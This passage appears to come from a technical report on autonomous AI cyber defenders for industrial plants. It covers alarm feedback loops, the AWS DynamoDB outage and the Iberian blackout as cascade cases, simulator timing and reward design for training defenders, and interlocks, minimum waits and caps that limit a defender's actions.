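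The window has to be long enough to include the slowest effect of a restart. If the historian delivers data in five-minute batches, a detector that uses the historian may not react to the restart until the next batch arrives. A longer window includes more coincidental alarms, but the correction accounts for those.

Alarms can also cluster for reasons other than the defender's actions, which is a harder problem. A nightly backup or a persistent attacker can trigger several restarts in a row, and the calculation would wrongly attribute all but the first to the defender. To avoid this, engineers can deliberately restart the PLC at quiet times while the defender only records what it would have done. If it would have restarted the PLC again after 20 of 50 deliberate restarts, the gain is about 0.40, give or take 0.14. If it would not have done so after any of the 50, the gain could still be as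 high as about 0.06.

Engineers also need to count different kinds of action together. Suppose each restart leads the defender to block 1.5 senders on average, and each block leads to 0.8 restarts. Neither action directly causes more of its own kind, so counting them separately would give a gain of zero for each. But the number of restarts grows by a factor of 1.2 with every cycle from restart to block and back.

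Even a careful estimate of the gain holds only for the conditions in the log. In the pump example, the gain is zero while at least four pumps are running, because isolating the first pump sets off no alarms. A year of logs with only single false alarms would not show what happens after two.

### When moved addresses look like probes

Measurements of BALLAST, the system that changes network addresses and checks the effect with a digital twin, show that its defence causes false alarms. Its controller watches for messages to addresses that no machine is currently using, since a legitimate machine has no reason to send one. The controller limits a sender to one packet a second after more than five such messages in 60 seconds, and blocks it for five minutes after more than ten.

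An address change can make a legitimate sender look like a scanner. If a message is on its way when the controller withdraws the old address, it arrives at an address no machine is using. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues point out that the controller can't distinguish such a message from a probe. They counted how often this happened among roughly 110,000 legitimate traffic flows in each 30-minute run of their emulated plant.

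| Method | Legitimate flows flagged as probes | Approximate number per run |
|---|---|---|
| Changes at random intervals | 8.20% | 9,000 |
| RL-MTD, the earlier learned method | 4.50% | 5,000 |
| Blind changes every 60 seconds | 2.10% | 2,300 |
| Changes when traffic looks unusual | 0.80% | 900 |
| BALLAST | 0.03% | 33 |

BALLAST keeps old and new addresses active together for 16 milliseconds, so nearly every message arrives. A run with about 11 address changes produces 33 flags, or about three per change, which is too few to restrict even one sender. RL-MTD withdraws old addresses immediately. If its 5,000 flags were spread evenly over the plant's seven machines, each machine would collect about 24 a minute, more than twice the number that leads to a block. A five-minute block would cut a PLC off for 600 scan cycles.

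The 150-fold difference comes mostly from how each method changes addresses, since both use the same sign to detect a probe. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues attribute the difference to the overlap. They saw heavy packet loss when they removed the overlap, which supports their explanation only indirectly because that test didn't measure false alarms.

These percentages don't measure alarm gain. BALLAST's policy decides when to change addresses based on how predictable they are, the load on the network and the state of the process, so a flagged message doesn't trigger another change. The method that changes addresses when traffic looks unusual is at greater risk of a runaway loop, because one change could create the unusual traffic that triggers the next. The tests show no sign of such a loop. This method had the most predictable addresses of any that changed them, which suggests that it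 changed them rarely.

### Stale plans and false health checks at AWS

In October 2025, conventional automation at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, caused a series of failures that lasted more than 14 hours. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes them to a software defect and mentions neither an attacker nor an AI defender. AWS wrote the report itself, so it is not an independent investigation.

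The failures began at 23:48 Pacific time on 19 October with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Other programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. A planning program regularly produces a new list of addresses, called a DNS plan, and three independent programs called Enactors apply the plans. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the previous one.

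That night, one Enactor was unusually slow. While it was working through its plan, a second Enactor applied a much newer one and began to delete old plans. The slow Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main regional entry and replaced the new plan with its own. It had earlier checked that its plan was newer than the previous one, but that check was now out of date. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted the old plan while it was in use, which removed every address for the entry. The deletion also left the system in a state that blocked further updates, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They had restored the DNS records by 02:25.

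Each Enactor followed its rules, but one relied on a stale check and the other deleted something without accounting for whether it was in use. A defender can make the same mistakes, for instance by restarting the PLC based on a minute-old level check.

Unlike the first chain of errors, the next failure kept itself going. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, keeps a lease for each of its physical servers and checks in with each server every few minutes to maintain it. These checks needed DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring throughout the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to restore them all. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and the system queued more work to try again, a state AWS calls congestive collapse. Engineers had no established recovery procedure. At 04:14 they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines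 in the management system, which cleared the queues. All the leases were back by 05:28.

EC2 could now start new virtual machines, but a backlog delayed their network settings. AWS's load balancers, which distribute incoming connections among servers, use a health checker that regularly tests the servers and removes any that fail. The checker began testing new machines before their network settings had arrived. Healthy machines would fail one test and pass the next, so the checker kept removing them and putting them back.

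The alternating results increased the load on the checker until its tests ran late. The delays triggered an automatic failover, which took more working capacity out of service. Customers' connections failed where the remaining capacity was too small for an application's traffic. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 06:52, but the automatic failover kept running until engineers switched it off at 09:36. All the healthy capacity then returned to service, and the extra connection errors stopped.

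AWS's account shows that false test failures overloaded the checker, which then caused working capacity to be removed. AWS doesn't report whether the remaining servers became overloaded and failed their own tests too, as in the pump example, though it is reasonable to suspect they did. It also doesn't say how many removals there were, so the alarm gain is unknown.

Other automatic repairs made recovery harder because they depended on services that were still failing. Failed health checks caused machines behind Lambda, a service that runs customers' code, to shut down while EC2 was struggling to start new ones. Redshift, a data warehouse, tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, but the replacements couldn't start, which left some customers' databases unavailable until early on 21 October. A defender that plans to replace a machine with a clean copy should check that it can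 start the copy before removing the machine.

### Protective disconnections in the Iberian blackout

At AWS, many of the machines that the health checks removed were healthy. In the blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, protective equipment made matters worse even where it measured the danger correctly.

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary from the European association of grid operators, reports that a panel of 49 experts concluded that many interacting factors had caused the blackout. The Sun's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage report says*, published before the final report, says that Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said nothing in the findings indicated a cyber-attack. Conventional automated protection, rather than an AI defender, disconnected the generators.

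The voltage on a power grid depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded transmission lines tend to raise it. Many Spanish generators were absorbing reactive power that day, and they had protection that disconnected them if the voltage got too high. Each disconnection protected one generator but removed some of the absorption that was holding the voltage down, which made the remaining generators more likely to disconnect.

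ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's presentation to the press, gives the times and sizes of the main losses.

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Wind and solar plants near Granada disconnect | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
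| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The remaining alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |

The second loss came 19 seconds after the first, and the third about a second after the second. According to gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog that reprints part of the final report, the voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above its nominal value for only 16 seconds. Under the rules for classifying grid incidents, a voltage violation has to last more than 30 seconds, so this was too short to count as one.

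Earlier countermeasures had made the grid more vulnerable. In the half hour before the blackout, power flows oscillated twice, for several minutes each time. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the final report, explains that operators in Spain and France responded by cutting exports and reconnecting transmission lines. These measures damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, because the lines then carried less power. The panel notes that the voltage was still within its permitted range.

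The voltage had also dipped at times during the oscillations, so operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. This was a correct response to the dips, but it left less protection against a later rise in voltage. When the voltage rose at 12:32, only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators had to switch the rest on manually, and they didn't have time.

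*Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by EPRI, a US research institute for the power industry, counts more than 100 manual switching actions that morning that affected voltage control. EPRI notes that operators commonly rely on software that reassesses the grid every 5 or 10 minutes, and that rapid switching can outpace it. EPRI doesn't claim that this happened in Spain, because the reports it reviewed didn't document which tools the control room had. The energy companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the study and have an interest in how investigators divide responsibility between power plants and the grid operator, so its emphasis on the operator's actions calls for some caution.

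Several design choices strengthened the feedback. Renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less when their output fell, whatever the voltage. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, but generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. Some plants had protection that disconnected them below the required limit, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

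Automatic load shedding, the last line of defence, disconnects customers when generation falls short and the grid's frequency drops. It worked as designed but couldn't stop a collapse caused by high voltage. EPRI adds that load shedding can sometimes make high voltage worse on a grid with poor voltage control. This is a general warning rather than a finding about the blackout.

The panel's evidence for the feedback between disconnections and rising voltage is strong, and its simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The reports don't explain every loss. For example, small wind and solar plants reduced their output or disconnected in the minute before the first large loss, taking 208 MW off the grid for reasons that Power Magazine lists as unknown. The second loss may have had causes other than the first, so dividing 727 MW by 355 MW would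 not give a gain for the cascade.

Autonomous defenders could fail in the same way. This is an inference, but the mechanism doesn't depend on electricity. Suppose each pump at the waterworks had its own defender, which shut the pump down whenever its load became dangerous. Together the defenders could leave the town without water, even if each was right about its own pump.

### How to break the cycle

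The best way to lower the alarm gain is to change the action so that it raises fewer alarms, as BALLAST does by briefly keeping old addresses valid. Where side effects are unavoidable, the defender can predict them and tag the matching alarms so that they don't make it repeat the action. Before restarting the tank's PLC, for example, it would record that this PLC should be silent for up to 45 seconds and then send a burst of valve commands. It would tag alarms that fit this prediction, but not an alarm about a different machine or about a silence that lasts a full minute.

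Bayes' rule supports this treatment. A restarting PLC is equally likely to go silent with or without an attacker, so its silence should not change the defender's belief. If tags stopped 80 per cent of the further actions that the defender's own actions would otherwise trigger, a gain of 0.9 would fall to 0.18, and one false alarm would lead to an average of 1.2 actions instead of 10.

An attacker could exploit the tags by provoking a restart and acting during the 45 seconds that follow, so the defender should still log tagged alarms and pass them to the operators. It should also keep its own decisions out of its training data unless another source confirms them, such as a technician who has found an altered program on the PLC.

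Tags only work for side effects that the designers predicted. A cap on removals limits the damage from unpredicted ones, because a chain can't get longer than the cap allows, whatever the gain. AWS is adding a cap to its load balancers to limit how much capacity each can remove when health checks fail. For the five pumps, the cap should be one, because the town needs at least four. If the pumps are working at different rates or the town's demand changes, the defender has to recalculate the cap.

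Reaching the cap is also evidence that the detector may be faulty. Suppose each pump has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others. The chance that at least four of the five fail on the same day is about 1 in 20 million. Even if the detector develops a fault only once in 10,000 days, that is about 2,000 times more likely than four pumps failing. The defender should then stop removing pumps and alert an operator. The calculation doesn't rule out an attack, because an attacker could disable several pumps at once.

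To tell an attack from a faulty detector, the defender or the operator needs a measurement that the defender's actions can't interrupt or distort. For the pumps, this could be the pressure in the town's mains, measured by a sensor with its own network link. If the pressure is normal while four pumps appear to have failed, the detector is probably wrong. For the AWS load balancers, it could be a record of whether customers' connections were succeeding, collected separately from the health checks. Before isolating part of a network, the defender should confirm that at least one such measurement will keep arriving.

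Operators of the Iberian grid had plenty of voltage readings, but they also needed to know how much more reactive power the grid could absorb. The panel recommends making that reserve visible in real time. It also recommends that grid operators investigate unexpected disconnections during normal operation to find faulty protection settings before a large disturbance. A waterworks could likewise investigate every restart that closely follows another, even if the tank stayed well within its safe range.

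## Training a defender on realistic feedback

A learned defender could discover in training that its own restarts set off alarms, but only if restarts set off alarms in the simulator. It can learn to allow for late readings, slow actions and falling water levels only if the simulator includes them.

### How a policy absorbs a simulator's timing

At each step of training, the simulator calculates the next state from the current state and the actions of the defender and the attacker. Training takes far too many of these steps to run on real equipment. Each of Le and Stadler's training runs covered 5 million periods of 30 seconds, or nearly five years of plant time. According to *CSLE* (2026), which describes a platform for developing defenders, a defensive change can take several minutes on a realistic copy of a network. The platform's simulator replaces that change with a calculation that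 takes milliseconds.

Simulators save much of this time by skipping the minutes when an action is under way, but those are the minutes when a defender is most likely to misread its process. Suppose a restart of the tank's PLC takes no time in the simulator. The PLC then goes silent only when an attacker disables it, so the policy learns that silence always means an attack. The policy could score perfectly in the simulator and still, at the waterworks, mistake the 40 seconds of silence after its first restart for an attack and restart the PLC again.

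Le and Stadler acknowledge that their model unrealistically assumes actions "have immediate effects". They note that real actions happen at irregular times, differ in duration and affect the system after a delay, but that modelling this would make learning require more computation. The model also leaves out operational safety, so their defender trained on millions of periods in which no reset took time, failed or lowered a water level.

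### Simulators with industrial equipment

These assumptions differ considerably across earlier work. *Autonomous Attack Mitigation for Industrial Control Systems* (Mern, Hatch and colleagues, 2021), from Stanford and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, simulates a plant with 50 PLCs and an attacker who prepares for months. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security* (Wilson, Menzies and colleagues, 2024), from a team led by BMT, the firm behind the naval trial, simulates a ship's machinery control system.

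Two newer studies give actions explicit durations. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) uses CAGE Challenge 4, a public benchmark in which five defenders protect parts of a military-style network. *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) presents a simulator of office and industrial networks that includes an attack meant to destroy PLCs.

| Study | What the defender observes | How long actions take | What disruption costs |
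|---|---|---|---|
| Mern and colleagues | Alarms, converted into a belief about each computer, and the true condition of every PLC | One-hour steps; scans take 2 or up to 8 hours | 0.002 for resetting a PLC, against 0.05 an hour for each disrupted PLC |
| Wilson and colleagues | Alerts that may not arrive, and the true state of any machine it acts on | Abstract steps, with an adjustable delay for each action | Penalties for actions and for isolating healthy machines |
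| Dudman and Bull | Signs of malicious programs and connections, with false and missed alarms | 1 to 5 steps; restoring a machine takes 5 | Unreliable services, with industrial machines counting double |
| Jankowski | A numerical summary of the eight latest log records in its zone, among other inputs | 1 step to isolate a machine, 4 to replace login keys throughout the network | 2 points for isolating a clean machine in the ransomware scenario; 10,000 for losing a PLC in the industrial ones |

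Mern and colleagues ran 100 simulated attacks against each of four policies. One was a playbook of fixed responses to alarms, and another was a belief-based rule that selected actions according to the estimated state of each machine.

| Policy | PLCs offline at the end | Average disruption cost per step | Average number of compromised computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Playbook | 0 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
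| Belief-based rule | 5.6 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Largely random actions | 0 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Even largely random actions kept every PLC running, so the learned policy's success in doing so is little evidence of skill. Its real advantage was causing nearly 30 per cent less disruption than the playbook. It also coped better with an attacker faster than the one it trained against, losing no PLCs while the playbook lost an average of 0.45 per attack.

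One-hour steps suit an attack that takes months, but a policy trained with them can't learn anything about much faster events. A restart takes 40 seconds, and the tank could fall from 3 metres to its lower limit in less than 15 minutes with its inlet shut. Mern and colleagues also assumed that the defender could directly observe whether an attacker had disrupted a PLC, but Stuxnet hid its disruption by replaying earlier readings.

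In the ship study, two cooperating defenders had 50 steps to clear an infection from the ship's network. To test the effect of missing alerts, Wilson and colleagues varied the chance that each alert got through and trained the defenders at each setting. They scored a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

| Chance that an alert gets through | Average outcome | Average length (steps) |
|---|---|---|
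| 100% | 0.9995 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 0.996 | 3.9 |
| 75% | 0.977 | 5.8 |
| 50% | 0.791 | 23.0 |
| 25% | 0.546 | 43.5 |
| 0% | 0.496 | 50.0 |

Wilson and colleagues report that the defenders won more than 97.5 per cent of episodes when 75 per cent of alerts got through. The average outcome could mean a win rate anywhere from 95.4 to 97.7 per cent, because draws also raise the average. Even at the low end, the defenders tolerated some missing alerts, but losing half of all alerts made recovery take seven times as long. The table doesn't show how defenders trained with perfect alerts would cope if the alerts began to fail.

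A win requires that no machine is still infected or isolated. An isolated machine doesn't operate, so defenders could keep some of the ship's control equipment out of service for all 50 steps and still get a draw.

### What happens while an action is in progress

In CAGE Challenge 4, a defender can't begin a new action until its last one has finished. If it tries, the simulator silently replaces the new action with "sleep". Suppose the defender starts restoring a machine, which takes five steps, and in the fifth step tries to remove a malicious program from another machine. The simulator ignores the attempt, but the restoration then finishes and the reward improves, so the learning algorithm credits the improvement to a removal that never happened.

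Dudman and Bull prevented this with "action waiting", which withholds observations from the policy until its action is complete. They combined it with new rewards and a policy that chooses from five general actions, such as restoring the most compromised machine, while ordinary software picks the target. Over 100 test episodes, a single policy used in all parts of the network scored −2,048 on average, compared with −2,825 for conventional learned defenders and −6,650 with no defence. The new policy acted in 6 to 7 per cent of steps, while the conventional defenders acted in about a third.

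Action waiting was not enough by itself. Dudman and Bull tested conventional defenders with action waiting and the new rewards but without the simpler choice of actions. These defenders scored −6,300, hardly better than no defence. Because the rewards also changed, the test can't show whether action waiting helped or hurt. At a waterworks, hiding the readings during a restart would also prevent the policy from learning what a normal restart looks like.

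Jankowski handles action durations with a queue. An action that starts at step *t* and lasts *d* steps takes effect at *t* + *d*, and the defender's observation includes the time since the last step. If an attacker begins a five-step break-in at step 0 and the defender starts a one-step isolation at step 2, the isolation takes effect at step 3 and cancels the break-in. Log records of an action appear only when it finishes, so the defender has to act on earlier signs, such as a scan. The harder settings also delay the logs.

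This realism makes training slow. The full simulator runs about 144 steps a second on one computer, so 5 million steps would take nearly ten hours. A simplified version runs 4,096 copies at once, at 250,000 steps a second, and would take 20 seconds. It keeps the action timing but replaces the logs with one alert value per machine, and policies trained on it don't transfer to the full version. Jankowski has not yet fully trained policies on all the scenarios, so nobody knows how well a defender could learn from the realistic feedback.

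### Rewards that arrive late

A simulator can model every delay correctly and still teach the wrong behaviour if it gives the rewards at the wrong time. Suppose removing an intruder earns 10 points and the disruption from a reset costs 5. If both count immediately, a reset is worthwhile when the probability *p* of an intruder satisfies

10*p* > 5

or *p* above 50 per cent. Now suppose the penalty arrives ten steps later, when the tank runs low. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the penalty counts as only 5 × 0.9¹⁰ = 1.74 points, so the condition becomes

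10*p* > 1.74

The defender now resets the machine whenever *p* is above about 17 per cent. In the earlier workstation example, one traffic spike raised the probability of an attack to 21 per cent and a second raised it to 57 per cent. The defender therefore resets after the first spike, although by the designer's values it should wait for the second.

A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the error. The table shows the effect of the same ten-step delay at the discount factors that three of the studies used.

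| Discount factor | Used by | Penalty as counted | Reset if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Example only | 1.74 | 17% |
| 0.97 | Dudman and Bull | 3.69 | 37% |
| 0.99 | Le and Stadler | 4.52 | 45% |
| 0.9995 | Mern and colleagues | 4.98 | 50% |

These are not estimates of how often the defenders in those studies reset machines unnecessarily. For instance, Le and Stadler penalize a reset in the period when it happens, and Mern and colleagues penalize an action when it finishes.

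Ending the episode too early has a stronger effect than discounting. If an episode ends before the penalty for a reset arrives, the defender never receives it, so any chance of an intruder justifies the reset. With a ten-step delay, this applies to the last ten steps of every episode, so in a 100-step episode, a tenth of the defender's experience would teach it that resets carry no penalty.

Discounting can also bias the defender against acting. Suppose resetting a machine loses 5 points immediately but prevents a loss of 10 points ten steps later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, preventing that loss is worth only 3.49 points, less than the 5 lost by resetting, so the defender won't reset the machine even if an attack is certain. Attackers of industrial processes may spend months preparing, so the damage a reset prevents may be far in the future.

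The simplest remedy for delayed disruption is to penalise the defender for the expected disruption when the action begins. A simulator that models the tank can calculate how far a restart will lower the level and deduct the points at once. The threshold then returns to 50 per cent, whatever the discount factor.

Step length also affects how much weight a defender gives to delayed penalties. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* points out that a discount factor usually assumes steps of equal duration. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a penalty one hour away keeps only 30 per cent of its weight if steps last 30 seconds, but 99 per cent if they last an hour. Where durations vary, the designer can discount by elapsed time, multiplying a penalty *t* seconds away by γ^(*t*/30), where γ is the discount factor for 30 seconds.

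### Simple rewards and hidden compromises

Most simulators for cyber defence use dense rewards, which add up many bonuses and penalties at every step. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (February 2026), Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis compared these with sparse rewards, which give points only in a few situations. They used Yawning Titan, an abstract simulator with networks of 2 to 50 machines, and a faster version of CAGE 2. They trained each kind of defender 25 times per configuration and tested every policy in 1,000 episodes.

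Bates and colleagues also changed how they scored the defenders. Suppose two machines are compromised, the attacker takes over a third, and the defender restores it before the step ends. The reward and the next observation reflect only two compromised machines. They instead count the largest number compromised at any point in the step, which is three. This would matter at a waterworks, because an attacker who controls a PLC for 20 seconds of a 30-second step can still move a valve.

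The table shows the average number of compromised machines, so lower is better. In Yawning Titan, the "worst state" is one where every machine is compromised. In CAGE 2, it is one where the operational server, the attacker's final target, is disrupted.

| Reward | Yawning Titan | CAGE 2 | CAGE 2, worst 5% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for a secure network | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Bonus for a secure network, penalty for the worst state | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
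| Penalty for the worst state only | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Standard dense reward | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

(In CAGE 2, the bonus allows the attacker to remain in the part of the network with ordinary users' computers.)

Sparse rewards with a bonus for security clearly worked best in Yawning Titan. Using only a penalty for the worst state worked badly, partly because a defender seldom reaches that state as it improves, so it has little to learn from. In CAGE 2, defenders trained with only the bonus restored machines less often than those trained with the standard reward, even though the bonus includes no penalty for restoring them.

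The CAGE 2 results are less favourable than the averages suggest. In the worst 5 per cent of episodes, defenders that received only the security bonus did worse than those with the standard reward. They were much better at keeping attackers from gaining high-level access to the more important machines, but they let the attacker disrupt the operational server about nine times as often (0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03). In an industrial plant, that disruption would be the closest equivalent to physical harm.

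Timing had an even larger effect. In the 50-machine network, a defender trained with the reward that combined a bonus and a penalty had an average of 0.9 machines compromised when the attacker always moved first. When Bates and colleagues randomised who moved first, so that the attacker could sometimes act twice before the defender responded, the average rose to 18. Attackers and defenders in a plant do not take turns, so the lower figure is a poor guide to how well the defender would perform there.

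Two earlier studies complicate the case for sparse rewards. Mern and colleagues found that their basic reward gave too little guidance over 5,000 steps, so they added a bonus for securing compromised machines. Wilson and colleagues trained defenders that won almost every episode when their rewards depended only on the state of the ship's network, but these defenders took about 10 steps to win. Adding action penalties and a reward for the outcome reduced this to about 3. Bates and colleagues don't claim that sparse rewards are always better. Their 100-step episodes began with a secure or nearly secure network, so their defenders often received the sparse reward's bonus early in training.

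For the tank, a sparse reward could give one point for each step in which the network is secure and the water level is between 1 and 4 metres. Without the water-level condition, the policy could receive the maximum reward even if the town had no water.

A language model can also help with rewards without slowing down the finished defender. In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) asked a language model for advice during training, gave the policy a small bonus for following it, and then discarded the language model. On CAGE 2, against an attacker who takes the direct route, the final average score was −17.9, compared with −21.5 without the advice. These tests, published in October 2026, used a simulated office network and 100-step episodes. If the language model didn't mention a newly compromised machine, the program gave the full bonus for restoring it. That default would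 need to change where restoring a machine could stop a pump.

### What to put into the simulator

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, published in April 2026, collects recommendations from a workshop of 25 specialists. It distinguishes two reasons a defender may do worse in a real network than in training. The simulated machines, users and attackers may be unrealistic, or the designers may have poorly translated a realistic network into observations, actions, time steps and rewards.

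Its main proposals on timing are to let actions overlap and vary in duration, to vary the delay before their effects appear, and to include events that happen whatever the defender does. It advises against making attackers and defenders take turns. If turns are unavoidable, designers should test how much the results depend on the turn order.

The observations should come from tools a real defender would have. The workshop's participants criticised "magic" observations, such as a list of which machines are compromised. The PLC conditions that the defender observes directly in the study by Mern and colleagues could be another example. The defender should also be able to observe the effects of its actions. Designers should compare a simplified simulator with a realistic copy of the network or with real data.

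These proposals are expert judgement rather than experimental results. Bates and Hicks contributed to them, so the recommendation to prefer sparse rewards doesn't independently support their own study.

For the waterworks, a training simulator would need at least these features:

| Feature | In the tank's simulator | What the policy may learn without it |
|---|---|---|
| Variable delay | Each reading's age comes from delays measured at the plant, including busy periods | Every reading is current |
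| Dropped and repeated readings | Some messages disappear, and the server repeats the last level during a restart | A steady level is a true level |
| Actions that take time | A restart takes 35 to 45 seconds and occasionally fails | Silence after a restart means an attack |
| Process dynamics | The level falls by 2.5 millimetres a second while the inlet is shut | A restart is as safe at 1.05 metres as at 3 |

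Real gaps in the readings often have causes, so simulating random faults is not enough. If the simulator drops 10 per cent of readings independently, it will drop all of any given eight in a row only about once in 100 million times. A restart of the tank's PLC removes about eight in a row every time. The simulator therefore has to produce this gap when the PLC restarts, or the policy will still treat the gap as extraordinary.

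Training with far more attacks than a real plant sees can also teach the policy to trust alarms too much. The detector in the earlier example is 950 times more likely to raise an alarm during an attack than at other times. If half of the training intervals contain an attack, 99.9 per cent of its alarms are right, so the policy learns to trust them. At a plant with attacks in 1 of 100,000 intervals, less than 1 per cent would be right. Training still needs many attacks, because a realistic number would give the policy almost nothing to learn from. One way to limit the problem is to calculate the belief outside the policy, using the plant's own estimate of how common attacks are, and give the policy that belief instead of the raw alarm.

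### Evidence from real equipment

There is little evidence that simulator training carries over to equipment. Britain's ARCD programme tried to move a defender from a simulator called PrimAITE to PalisAIDE, a test system of virtual machines and hardware. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* reports that the move had some success but was a significant engineering challenge. The paper gives no figures for the defender's performance, and Frazer-Nash gives none for BMT's naval trial.

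Le and Stadler's defender has moved only from a simulator to an emulated plant, whose tanks were also software. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) states that defenders trained in CybORG, the software behind the CAGE challenges, are not in operational use. The paper attributes this to the mismatch between the simulator's fixed rules and real conditions, and adds actions to CybORG for isolating, reconnecting and patching machines.

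The clearest measurements of transfer from a simulator to industrial hardware come from an attacker. Pasikhani and colleagues trained an attacker in a simulator, and it still disrupted production on their physical mixing rig. This shows that a policy trained in a simulator can work on hardware, but an attacker's task is easier than a defender's because it can succeed by disturbing the process in any of several ways. A defender has to stop the attack without disturbing the process too much itself.

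## Setting limits, fallbacks and human approval

Even a well-trained defender will sometimes misread its process, so the plant needs limits outside the defender that still work when this happens. If the rule against restarting a PLC twice in a row is part of a learned policy or a language model's instructions, the error that leads to a second restart may also override the rule.

The table gives possible settings for the town's tank, assuming the inlet can deliver 80 litres a second and the town draws 70 at peak times. The cap comes from the earlier example of five pumps. All the figures are illustrative.

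| Safeguard | Setting | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock against overflow | A float switch at 3.9 m closes the inlet | The top 10 cm of the tank goes unused |
| Interlock against draining | A float switch at 1.2 m disconnects the restart command | An attacker in the PLC stays there while the tank is low |
| Minimum wait | 6 minutes between restarts | An attacker who survives a restart gains 6 minutes |
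| Cap on disconnections | One of the five pumps | If an attacker controls two pumps, one stays connected |
| Expiry | Network blocks end after 5 minutes unless renewed | An attacker can wait for the block to end |
| Fallback for old readings | After 4 minutes without a new level, no restarts or isolation | An attacker who cuts off the readings disables these responses |

### Interlocks the defender can't change

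An interlock is a hard-wired or separately programmed rule that prevents a dangerous state whatever other software commands. At the waterworks, the upper float switch could cut the power to an inlet valve that closes when it loses power. If the inlet is fully open and the town draws nothing, the level rises by 4 millimetres a second. If the valve takes 10 seconds to close, the level rises at most another 4 centimetres, so the water stops no higher than 3.94 metres, leaving at least 6 centimetres for waves.

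The lower switch breaks the circuit that carries the defender's restart command. At peak demand, a 45-second restart lowers the level by 16 centimetres, so a restart that begins at 1.2 metres ends at 1.04, just inside the safe range. A shield could apply the same rule, but it would rely on a reading or a forecast, while the switch works even when the supervisory server is repeating an old level.

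These protections are only useful if an attacker can't change them either. The version of Stuxnet that Langner described infected the controllers that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure, and a safety controller that shares a network and programming software with the PLC could be infected the same way. The defender should not be able to send commands to the safety controller. Staff would then have to handle an attack on it themselves, which is slower, but CISA lists bypassed safety processes among the main risks of adding AI to a plant.

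### Working out the minimum wait

A minimum wait prevents a series of restarts from draining the tank, provided that the tank can refill between them. Let *D* be the town's demand, *Q* the most the inlet can deliver and *R* the length of a restart. The tank loses *DR* litres during the restart and then refills at *Q* − *D* litres a second, so the wait has to be at least

*w* = *DR* / (*Q* − *D*)

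With *Q* = 80 litres a second and *R* = 45 seconds, the result depends heavily on demand.

| Demand (litres a second) | Water lost in a restart (litres) | Minimum wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,250 | 75 seconds |
| 60 | 2,700 | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 70 | 3,150 | 5 minutes 15 seconds |
| 75 | 3,375 | 11 minutes 15 seconds |

A wait based on average demand would be far too short in the evening. When demand is 80 litres a second, no wait is long enough, because the inlet can't refill the tank.

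For a peak demand of 70 litres a second, a six-minute wait between restarts is reasonable because the tank regains more water during the wait than it loses in a restart. With a 30-second wait, a series of false alarms at peak demand would take the tank from 3 metres to below its limit after 17 minutes, during the fourteenth restart. The six-minute wait also allows time for the historian's data, which arrives every five minutes, to include the effect of the restart.

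The drawback is a slower response to a real attack. If the first restart fails to remove an attacker who is keeping the inlet shut, the defender has to wait and then restart again. The two restarts and the wait between them take 450 seconds, during which the level falls by 1.58 metres. A tank that starts at 3 metres would drop to 1.42 metres, which is acceptable. A tank that starts at 2.5 metres would fall below its limit before the second restart finished, so the defender would need another response, such as asking an operator to open a bypass pipe by hand.

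The timer belongs in the equipment that carries out the restart. It should start when any restart ends, including one that a technician ordered, because the tank loses the same amount of water either way. Responses that don't lower the water level, such as blocking a sender, can have shorter waits.

### Caps, expiry dates and old readings

A cap on disconnections has to change with demand and with what is already out of service. If *n* pumps are available, each can deliver *c* litres a second and the town needs *D*, the defender may remove at most

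*n* − ⌈*D*/*c*⌉

pumps, where the brackets mean rounding up. For the five pumps this gives the cap of one, but if a pump is already in pieces on the workshop floor, the cap is zero. Plants with several defenders need one shared count, or together the defenders could still remove every pump. Two that checked the count at the same moment could both take the last permitted place.

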